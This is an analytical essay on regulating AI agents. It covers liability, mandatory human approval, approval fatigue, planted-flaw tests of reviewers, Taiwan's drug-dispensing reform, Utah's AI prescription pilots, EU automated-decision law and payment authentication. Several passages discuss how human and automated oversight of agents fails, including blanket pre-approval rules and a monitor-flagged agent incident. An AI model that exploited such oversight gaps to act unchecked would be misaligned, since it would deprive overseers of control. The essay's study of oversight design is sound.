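| A shop blocks agents (private) | No | Yes, if the shop agrees | Yes, at a rival shop | Rarely |
| An insurer excludes agents' errors (private) | Probably, as insurers see fewer claims | Yes, for a higher premium | Yes, with a rival insurer | Only if the policy demands a real check |
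| A licensed person must sign (legal) | No | No | Sometimes, if the work can move abroad | Only if she reads what she signs |

A regulator can't preserve a technical friction, because AI companies are working to remove it and users can decide to accept what remains. A private friction lasts as long as somebody profits from it. Amazon can allow other companies' agents at any time, and shoppers can switch to shops that already do.

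A regulator can, however, take that choice away from the shop. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a person may use an agent inside her own account. If the platform can veto the agent, the user and the agent's supplier invest too little in making it work well there, because the platform could block it after they have invested. If the user alone decides, the supplier has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people. Zhang and Xu would require platforms to admit any agent that meets certain conditions, such as letting the user revoke its permission and letting auditors trace its actions, but platforms could refuse all others. This arrangement performs better in their simulations, but the simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the argument without testing it.

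Only legal frictions can stay the same however capable AI becomes and however much both sides want to remove them. They hold best when what the customer needs is tied to one country. For example, a driver needs insurance that her own country recognizes, so if domestic insurers must have her signature, she can't avoid the requirement by using a foreign agent. A rule restricting contract summaries would be easier to avoid, because a company can send its contracts to another country.

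### Two rules applied to the three-step task

A legal friction is harder to enforce the more people save by ignoring it. In the three-step example from Demirer and colleagues, the work takes 39 minutes by hand, or 15.6 if an AI does all three steps in a chain and a person checks only the last output. Suppose a regulator requires a person to check every step that an AI does. The fastest way to comply is to do the first two steps by hand and give the AI only the third, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. The rule therefore adds 19.8 minutes per result, worth $9.90 at $30 an hour. A person saves that much by breaking the rule, for instance by clicking "approve" on outputs she hasn't read.

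If inspectors catch one violation in a hundred, a fine has to exceed $990 per result to outweigh this gain. With a perfect AI, obeying the rule would still take 32.5 minutes and breaking it would take 4, so the gain would rise to $14.25 and the fine needed to $1,425. Better AI wouldn't weaken the rule itself, but enforcing it would take a larger fine.

Suppose the regulator instead lets people check as little as they like, but adds a cost to every check, such as a report that the reviewer has to write. AI then saves time only if the report takes less than

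chance of success × time by hand − time for the check

The limit is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 minutes for the third step alone and 0.2565 × 39 − 4, or about 6.0 minutes, for the full chain. If a report takes 5 minutes, people who use the AI only for the third step will stop, while those who hand over all three steps will continue. The regulator has then eliminated the use closest to advice while leaving the most autonomous one in place. The chain needs almost four reports per result, but it saves more time than they take.

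The order would reverse if the chain succeeded less than about 18 percent of the time. But better AI widens the difference. With a perfect AI, the limits would be 4 minutes for the third step and 35 minutes for the chain.

The effect of the charge depends heavily on what it applies to. The table lists the charge, in minutes or the equivalent in money, at which each use of the AI stops being worthwhile.

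| Charge on | AI does the third step only | AI does all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each check by a person | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Each finished output that a person signs off | 3.6 | 23.4 |
| Each step the AI runs | 3.2 | 0.3 |

A charge on each step the AI runs adds most to the cost of the full chain, which runs about twelve steps for every good result. Above 0.3 minutes per step, it is cheaper to chain only the first two steps and check the third separately. Above 2.7 minutes, it is cheaper to do the first two by hand. A regulator who wants to keep people involved should therefore avoid adding paperwork to their reviews and, if anything, charge for the AI's steps. But suppliers could avoid part of that charge by redesigning an agent to do in one step what used to take two.

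### Making someone pay for mistakes

A regulator can also leave the division of work to the parties and decide who is liable when the work goes wrong. Suppose each wrong result costs $100 and, as before, the person misses one bad result in ten. About 22 percent of the results she accepts are wrong if the AI does the full chain, compared with 1 percent if it does only the third step.

If the user is liable, handing the whole chain to the AI adds about $21 to her expected losses and saves her $11.65 of time, including the retries she skips when she misses an error, so she will use the AI only for the third step. If the supplier is liable, she will hand over everything, and the supplier can expect to pay about $22 per result. But a supplier that charges by the result will add this to its price, and she will go back to using the AI only for the third step. Who is liable can therefore matter little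 where prices adjust freely.

Who is liable matters more when one side can prevent mistakes cheaply and the other can't. Suppose the supplier could catch nine wrong results in ten for $2 per result, including the cost of redoing the work. A liable supplier would install this check because it would cut the supplier's cost per result from $22 to about $4. The chain would then be worth buying even at a price that covered the $4. When the user is liable, the supplier gains from the check only if she can tell that it works and will pay extra for it.

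If the supplier pays for everything, the user has no reason to check the results. Without her check, nearly three quarters of the chain's results would be wrong, and the supplier would pay about $74 for each result it delivered. This is one reason to divide liability. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that neither developers nor users fully control an autonomous system, and suggests rules that cover those who design, deploy and supervise agents. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the law already draws on two approaches. Product liability falls on the manufacturer, while vicarious liability falls on the person or company for whom the agent acts.

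*The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that full liability would lead an agent's creator or operator to control the agent tightly, limiting what it could achieve. A regulator who wants people to stay involved may want that tight control. The paper recommends starting with full liability and moving gradually toward insurance and deposits that the agent forfeits if it does damage.

Unlike a required check, liability loosens automatically as AI improves, because expected losses fall. The regulator doesn't need to know how reliable any particular AI is. But liability works only if someone notices the loss and can trace it, and the liable party can pay. Suppliers can also escape liability through their contracts unless the law forbids that. Liability also fits poorly with rules meant to prevent misconduct rather than compensate for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that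 such rules work through organizations and their employees, and asks how far a user should be responsible for a breach she neither wanted nor expected.

### When an approval becomes a formality

A law can require a person to approve a decision, but it can't easily make her think about it. She may hold formal authority while the AI has the real authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to them. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests and also found ways to avoid seeing them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules in effect allow any command.

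Reviewers reject more work when it comes in larger pieces. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change to a project's code in a *pull request*, and the change takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of pull requests made with an AI agent and 91.0 percent of those written by people. Acceptance also depends on the agent, averaging 83 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 45 percent for Copilot in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

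These reviews seem to change outcomes, but a rejection isn't always a judgment about quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most of the agents' rejected pull requests were duplicates, failed automated builds or tests, or were abandoned by reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 68 percent of pull requests reviewed only by people and 45 percent of those reviewed only by AI. Contributors and maintainers also abandoned more of the requests reviewed only by AI, so the gap doesn't show that AI reviewers are stricter.

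A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness either. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are bad. Two reviewers could both reject 3 percent, one by rejecting exactly the 30 bad proposals and the other by rejecting 30 at random, which would catch about one bad proposal.

To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to plant proposals known to be bad. If 100 were planted, the first reviewer would catch all of them and the second about three. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose this test for staff who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. They note that American regulators already use it elsewhere. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Most of the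 testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands failed the same kind of test.

The test needs a fair number of planted flaws. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. The test probably overstates how well reviewers normally do, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety company Apollo Research, say that AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

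Reviewers' own assessments are not a reliable measure of how well they are doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong.

Several easier tests can help show whether a person is really reviewing an AI's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares how often a reviewer overrides a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong, since someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't reviewing it. The paper also compares the time reviewers take with the time they have, and recommends that they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of cases where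 the reviewer agreed, and requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Requiring these reasons adds work to each check, so it could drive out cautious uses of AI before bold ones.

A reviewer may also spot a mistake but be unable to correct it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent overrides aren't enough to show good oversight, since reviewers can be wrong too, and recommends reading individual cases as well as counting them.

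### Whether the law should require approval

In February 2026, Anthropic argued against laws that would make people approve every action an agent takes. It wrote that such laws "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it, so Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to step in.

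Anthropic's later experiment supports the first half of this argument. The automatic reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product that its argument favours.

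Having to approve every action also draws a person's attention to the wrong ones. If an agent takes 124 actions to gather and compare insurance quotes and one to pay, approving all 125 at 20 seconds each takes more than 40 minutes. If the policyholder had to approve only the payment, she could spend ten minutes reading the policy and still save half an hour.

The second half of Anthropic's argument, that watching can replace approving, is weaker outside software. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, verifying the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Watching also takes time to have an effect. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, which is long enough for an agent to make a great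 many payments.

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), supporters of mandatory human oversight usually argue that people handle unusual situations better than AI and take ethics into account. The paper objects that organizations use an AI only if it is very good at its task, so its errors are rare and hard to spot, and that people have not been able to improve on its accuracy.

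A better argument for a mandate is that whoever skips a check often leaves a customer or a stranger to bear the consequences. Competition gives companies another reason to skip checks. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law and expect companies in a race to hand over to AI even the steps of AI research that people still do. A company that kept a check out of caution would fall behind. A rule requiring the check would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against rivals in other countries, which it wouldn't bind.

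These arguments support requiring a few approvals rather than many. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report which decisions they reserve for people, such as large training runs and the deployment of new models. They also want companies to report how often those people override flawed proposals planted among the real ones. Claude Code's users rejected far more of its plans than of its individual commands, which suggests that people exercise judgment when asked about something large enough to think about. Anthropic also advises customers to review high-stakes changes to their live systems themselves.

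Lawmakers would find it harder to set a percentage of cases that people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Any single required percentage would have meant too much review for one system or too little for the other.

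### What restriction costs, and who bears the cost

Keeping AI in an advisory role would also change what people earn. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy in which people differ in how many problems they can solve. Those who know less do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to those who know more. AI agents all have the same knowledge. If they are autonomous, they can do the work or advise on it; otherwise they can only advise.

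The model gives the wages below when people's knowledge is spread evenly, the AI can solve 85 percent of problems, and helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting it. A person who could solve every problem would produce 1 unit of output if she worked alone.

| | Wage of the least knowledgeable | Wage of the most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI that can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |
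| AI that can also work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |

When AI can only advise, its advice is free because some computers are idle. Someone who can't solve any problems herself can then solve 85 percent of them with the AI's help and keep everything she produces. When AI can also work alone, it could be producing something during each hour it spends advising her, so she has to pay for its help and keeps only half of what she produces. The most knowledgeable person prefers autonomous AI because she can have about thirteen agents do routine work and help them with the 15 percent of problems they can't solve, whereas an AI that only advises competes with her.

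In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is always higher with autonomous AI, so a restriction makes the economy poorer. It also moves income from experts and the owners of computers to people with little knowledge. Ide and Talamàs don't estimate the size of the loss, and a later version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* leaves that to future research. The model also assumes abundant computing power and leaves out the harm that autonomous agents might do to other people, which is the main reason for restricting them.

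The effects also differ between countries. In the later version, the same AI can count as basic in an economy with many knowledgeable people and as advanced in a poorer one. Basic autonomous AI leaves the least knowledgeable people worse off than having no AI, while sufficiently advanced autonomous AI leaves them better off. Workers in rich countries may therefore have more reason to want a restriction than workers in poor ones, which would make it harder for governments to agree on a common rule.

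*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a restriction that would let agents act but contain the damage. Agents would trade in markets partly separated from the human economy, perhaps with their own currency and limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. The separation is meant to guard against something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently caused a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents' markets were fully open to the rest of the economy, or *permeable*, a similar crash could spread before people had time to react.

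The separation can't be complete, because a sealed market would be useless. An agent that could trade only with other agents, in a currency nobody else accepted, could not pay for car insurance. But the connections that make the market useful also let its problems spread to the wider economy, so Tomašev and colleagues would add layers of supervision. AI overseers would watch the market, other automated systems could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would judge only the hardest or most serious cases. This saves people's attention for the cases that need it, but relies on the AI overseers to recognize them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, for example with agents that manage a university campus's electricity.

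They also stress that no single company or person controls how permeable the agents' economy is. Suppose each of ten banks could earn an extra $1 million by connecting its agents to ordinary markets, and each connection added $2.5 million to the expected cost of a crash, shared equally among the ten. A bank that connects gains $1 million and bears only $250,000 of the cost it adds, so all ten connect and each ends up $1.5 million worse off. A regulator could prevent this by keeping all ten banks' agents out of ordinary markets. If it could restrict only nine, the tenth would still connect, and the other nine would bear $2.25 million of the expected cost it added.

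## Rules that have kept advice and execution apart

A rule that reserves a step for a person has to work even when people could save money by getting around it. Doctors in East Asia faced such a rule on medicines a generation ago, and AI companies and their customers now face similar rules on prescriptions, automated decisions and payments.

### Doctors who sell what they prescribe

A doctor who prescribes a drug gives advice, and whoever dispenses the drug carries out that advice. In much of East Asia, doctors used to do both, and kept the difference between what they paid for a drug and what the patient's insurer paid them. They earned more when they prescribed more, like insurance advisers on commission. Separating the two jobs removes that incentive, but the patient must also go to a pharmacy.

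Japan lets doctors dispense the drugs they prescribe, so researchers can measure how much the profit sways them. *Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka, 2007) examined prescriptions for high blood pressure and found that a drug's markup influenced whether doctors chose it, but that they responded more to what the patient would have to pay than to their own profit. *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (Iizuka, 2012) found that doctors choosing between a brand-name drug and its cheaper generic version often failed to take the patient's costs into account, and again responded to the difference in markups. Japan never banned doctors from dispensing, but the government cut the markups and paid doctors a fee for prescriptions that patients took elsewhere. Outside pharmacies now fill most prescriptions.

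Taiwan tried to ban doctors from dispensing drugs. Doctors there had dispensed drugs in about 97 percent of outpatient visits, and unofficial estimates put their profit at half of what they charged for the drugs. From March 1997, starting in Taipei and Kaohsiung, the law reserved dispensing for pharmacists. After doctors protested, the government let clinics go on dispensing if they employed a pharmacist. It also exempted some patients, including those under 3 or over 65.

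The rule started at different times in different cities, so its effect is fairly easy to see. The figures below use insurance claims from the three months before and after each start date to compare the cities that had the rule with two that did not.

| | Visits with no prescription, before and after | Drug spending per visit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Taipei and Kaohsiung, 1997** | | |
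| Clinics without a pharmacist | 4.7% → 20.9% | $3.21 → $2.88 |
| Clinics with their own pharmacist | 1.6% → 3.2% | $3.34 → $3.33 |
| Cities without the rule | 2.7% → 3.8% | $3.19 → $3.24 |
| **Chia-yi and Taichung, 1998** | | |
| Clinics without a pharmacist | 3.9% → 32.6% | $3.44 → $2.29 |
| Clinics with their own pharmacist | 1.8% → 3.4% | $3.58 → $3.68 |
| Cities without the rule | 2.6% → 3.7% | $3.31 → $3.36 |

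At clinics that lost the profit on drugs, doctors prescribed less often, and drug spending per visit fell by 12 percent in the first pair of cities and 36 percent in the second, relative to the cities without the rule. Almost nothing changed at clinics that employed the pharmacist, where a pharmacist now handed over the drugs, as the law required, but the money still went to the doctor.

Almost no clinics employed a pharmacist before the reform, but more than 60 percent did soon afterwards. A pharmacist's salary is a fixed cost, so large clinics used this workaround most. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, 95 percent of clinics with at least 2,000 visits a month hired a pharmacist, compared with 10 percent of those with fewer than 400. If the unofficial estimate is right, a clinic earned about $1.60 per visit from drugs. At 2,000 visits a month that is $3,200, which may well cover a salary, but at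 400 visits it is only $640. Chen, Chou and Hwang describe another workaround, in which clinics opened "next-door" pharmacies under the same roof. Two decades later, most primary care clinics in Taiwan still seemed to be keeping the income from drugs by employing pharmacists.

The ban also cost more than it appeared to. To make the ban acceptable, the government raised the consultation fee and doubled the dispensing fee, and total spending per visit did not detectably fall. Doctors didn't make up their losses by ordering more tests or seeing patients more often. Forbidding clinics to dispense through their own pharmacists might have saved another $64 million to $206 million a year, or 3.5 to 12 percent of outpatient drug spending, if the clinics with pharmacists had reacted like those without.

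That is a big assumption, since clinics chose whether to hire, and those with the most to gain from selling drugs presumably did. The effect may also fade. Drug spending in the first two cities fell by 38 cents per visit when measured over three months, but by 29 cents over nine. Doctors and outside pharmacies may have begun to share the profits, though nobody has shown that they did. The claims didn't list which drugs patients received, so some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. Much of Taiwan's antibiotic use was for colds and flu, which makes it more likely that most of them were unnecessary.

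South Korea adopted a stricter rule when it separated prescribing from dispensing in July 2000. From the start, clinics couldn't get around it by hiring a pharmacist. Doctors held four general strikes within months, each lasting more than a week, and the government raised their fees.

If the law requires only that a pharmacist, a physician or a reviewer take the last step, an AI company can do what the Taiwanese clinics did and hire one. Its reviewer may be conscientious, but she works for the firm that profits when she approves. A rule meant to remove a conflict of interest has to specify who may employ the person and who keeps the money.

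### AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, as in other American states, only a licensed practitioner may authorize a prescription. A computer can already question the patient, and a pharmacist hands over the drug, so the law reserves only the authorization for the practitioner. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

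A company could ask Utah to suspend the rule instead of evading it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a specific company to stop enforcing a particular rule for up to a year, if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. The health company Doctronic obtained such an agreement in October 2025 and opened its service in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though its title calls it a draft.

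To renew a prescription, a patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's AI matches the name, looks up her latest prescription in a national database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends one for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy she chooses. It passes doubtful cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include no controlled substances.

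Every prescription still carries a physician's name, but under the agreement the state's licensing division will not discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the physician keeps formal authority while the AI has real authority. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this arrangement as putting "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Patients can still sue, but a physician who can't lose her licence over a renewal she never saw has less reason to look at it.

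Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician. The gap is roughly what the step reserved for physicians is worth. Suppose a physician costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes to review a request. Each review then costs $5, and the company loses money on every renewal. If physicians review only one renewal in ten, the average cost drops to 50 cents per renewal. The service is therefore hard to sustain at $4 unless the state lets physicians review fewer renewals.

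The agreement sets out three phases of physician review. A physician was to approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients and review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, physicians would check between 5 and 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter. Each group of drugs now leaves that phase separately, only after patients have received 250 prescriptions in the group and with the state's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will approve 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

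Either number is small for establishing safety. By the rule used earlier for payments, 250 renewals without a serious error show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 percent. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would allow 1,200 serious errors. The agreement's benchmarks also rely on how often the physician agrees with the AI, and include no planted errors to reveal whether the physician was checking.

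The evidence before the pilot came from a different task than renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, of 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Diagnosing a new complaint is probably harder than renewing a prescription, but it doesn't test whether an AI detects that a drug is no longer suitable.

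According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months a practitioner still had to authorize every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk", while outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined attacker might exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had postponed measuring most of them until later phases.

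Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes more recent figures from Doctronic's reports to the state, which journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If only completed renewals count toward the 250, at most two groups of drugs can have qualified for the second phase. The AI may have completed about one in four requests because it is cautious, or because many patients gave up or asked for something it couldn't supply. Doctronic says its AI agreed with physicians 97 percent of the time and that no patient came to harm, but those are the company's own figures.

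Physicians objected, as they had in Taiwan, but they did not strike. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter to the state raising concerns, including how late the board had learned of the agreement. The state replied the next day that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Since then, a working group of the board has met regularly with the state's AI office to discuss new proposals.

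Critics wanted the AI to see a patient's full medical record. The database it consults shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not a blood test that shows failing kidneys or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring the record, but decided only to recommend that Doctronic encourage patients to share it. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that people renew many prescriptions with no more information than the AI has. Clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets a pharmacist supply up to 30 days of a non-controlled drug in an emergency without asking the prescriber. Requiring the record would also exclude many of the patients the service is for, since about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

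This comparison is the right one, though the memorandum concedes it is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The state reduced this risk by controlling which drugs the AI may renew, and it removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The memorandum also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and that any worrying answer go to a physician.

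It also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first provision and exempting renewals from the second. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. As the state removes the physician from individual decisions, it relies more on making the company pay for mistakes.

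Doctronic mostly lacks the incentive that corrupted prescribing in Taiwan. It sends prescriptions to a pharmacy of the patient's choice, and the agreement forbids it to sell the patient's data or use it for advertising. But it earns more when its AI passes fewer cases to physicians, because its fee is fixed and it has to pay for their time. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing on fewer cases. It is hard to see how that can be true of a $4 renewal, unless the state's audits catch cases that should have gone to a physician.

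In October 2026 Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, covering acne treatment, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and chooses the treatment, so it has far more to decide than Doctronic's AI does. To compensate, the state lets it prescribe only creams and other products for the skin, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe and who aren't pregnant or breastfeeding.

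Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot's price starts at $4.99 a month. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The state describes a somewhat stricter start, in which two physicians approve each prescription. It says a pilot can leave the first stage only if physicians and AI agree at least 95 percent of the time and the AI has missed none of the cases in which it must stop. It also says that later sampling is monthly and covers at least a tenth of cases, and that every case goes back to physicians after a serious incident. The pilot is too new to have produced results.

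### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. The decision is reserved for a human unless automating it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or done with her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

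The exceptions make a large difference to the cost. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year. If a reviewer earning €30 an hour spends five minutes on each, the reviews cost €250,000. If the bank instead refuses 20,000 applicants automatically, and one in twenty of them asks for a human review that takes 20 minutes, the reviews cost €10,000. The cheaper arrangement spends the reviewer's time on cases where the applicant already believes there is a mistake, but it doesn't help people who were wrongly refused and never asked for a review.

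Companies can try to get round Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer suggests, or by splitting the work so that one company gives the advice and another makes the decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities addresses the first method by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said employees had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

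The EU's highest court dealt with the second workaround in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled differently, neither company would have had to answer for the decision, since SCHUFA hadn't made one and the lender couldn't explain the score.

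Under this ruling, keeping an AI advisory may not be enough to avoid regulation, because the court looked at who had real authority. An adviser whose advice nearly always settles the matter can fall under a rule about decisions, even if a person at another company takes the final action. But applying the ruling requires finding out how heavily the lender relied on the score, which an outsider can rarely observe.

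Article 22 doesn't stop a policyholder from using an AI agent to renew her car insurance, since she is the one delegating. It could apply to an insurer whose system refuses to cover her. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too much, override them and stop them. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, hiring, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual results, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

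The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Industry had complained about the timetable, and the technical standards companies needed were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. Even on the original schedule, the duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026, so nobody can yet measure Article 14's effects.

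Article 22 has lasted longer, but lawmakers are loosening it too. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British companies may now automate most decisions with significant effects if they tell the person affected and let them contest the result with a human, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a smaller change that would let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Both changes move the step reserved for a human from before the decision to after it.

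There are no good measurements of whether Article 22 has improved decisions. The court cases show that some people got a review they would not otherwise have had, but not how often reviewers change a result.

### Approving each payment

Payment is the hardest step of the insurance renewal to reverse, and European law reserves it fairly explicitly for the customer. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must authenticate a customer who starts an electronic payment by at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For online payments, the resulting code must also be tied to the amount and the recipient. An AI agent that finds a good policy while the policyholder is asleep can't provide her fingerprint.

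The rule applied from September 2019, but so many shops and banks were unprepared that regulators gave them until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments, and Britain took until March 2022. Authentication takes little of a customer's time per payment, but the total across all payments is large. If it takes half a minute and her time is worth €30 an hour, each payment uses 25 cents' worth of her time.

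Regulators built that trade-off into the exemptions. Banks may skip authentication for most payments up to €30, for recipients the customer has put on a trusted list, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient. They may also skip it for larger payments that look safe, if their overall fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments the limits are these:

| Largest payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Average fraud on a payment of that size |
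|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

The last column multiplies the first two. At these limits, the time a customer would spend authenticating a payment is worth more than the fraud it could prevent, even if authentication stopped all fraud. A bank that gets better at spotting fraud can let more payments through without authentication, and one that gets worse loses the exemption, without any change in the law. An ideal rule for AI agents would work in roughly the same way, but banks know their fraud rate because customers notice fraud and complain, and most tasks lack that feedback.

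Authentication seems to reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where authentication may not be required. Payments to distant countries are probably riskier anyway, which would explain part of the difference.

An agent can pay within these rules in several ways. The simplest is for the user to approve each purchase at the end, as with ChatGPT Wallet. This requires one handoff and leaves the most consequential step to her. Small purchases and payments to trusted recipients may not need even that approval. The third way is a mandate, where she authenticates once and the seller then collects payments without her. Sellers have long used mandates for subscriptions and hotel bills. Instead of requiring her to approve each amount, European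 law gives her eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund if the mandate didn't state the exact amount and the seller takes more than she could reasonably have expected.

Card networks have built on the same idea. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a code that only a particular agent can use, and let the cardholder limit what the agent may spend. Google followed in September 2025 with a protocol in which the user digitally signs her instructions, so the agent can later prove it had permission. These systems help a bank recognize an agent and trace a disputed order.

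Signed instructions don't obviously satisfy the European rule by themselves, because the authentication code has to be tied to an exact amount and a specific payee. An instruction to spend "up to €600 on car insurance" specifies neither, so the policyholder would still have to approve the final payment unless an exemption or a mandate applies. Regulators could change that by accepting a limit in place of an exact amount and a type of seller in place of a named one. They would then have to decide who pays when the agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong thing.

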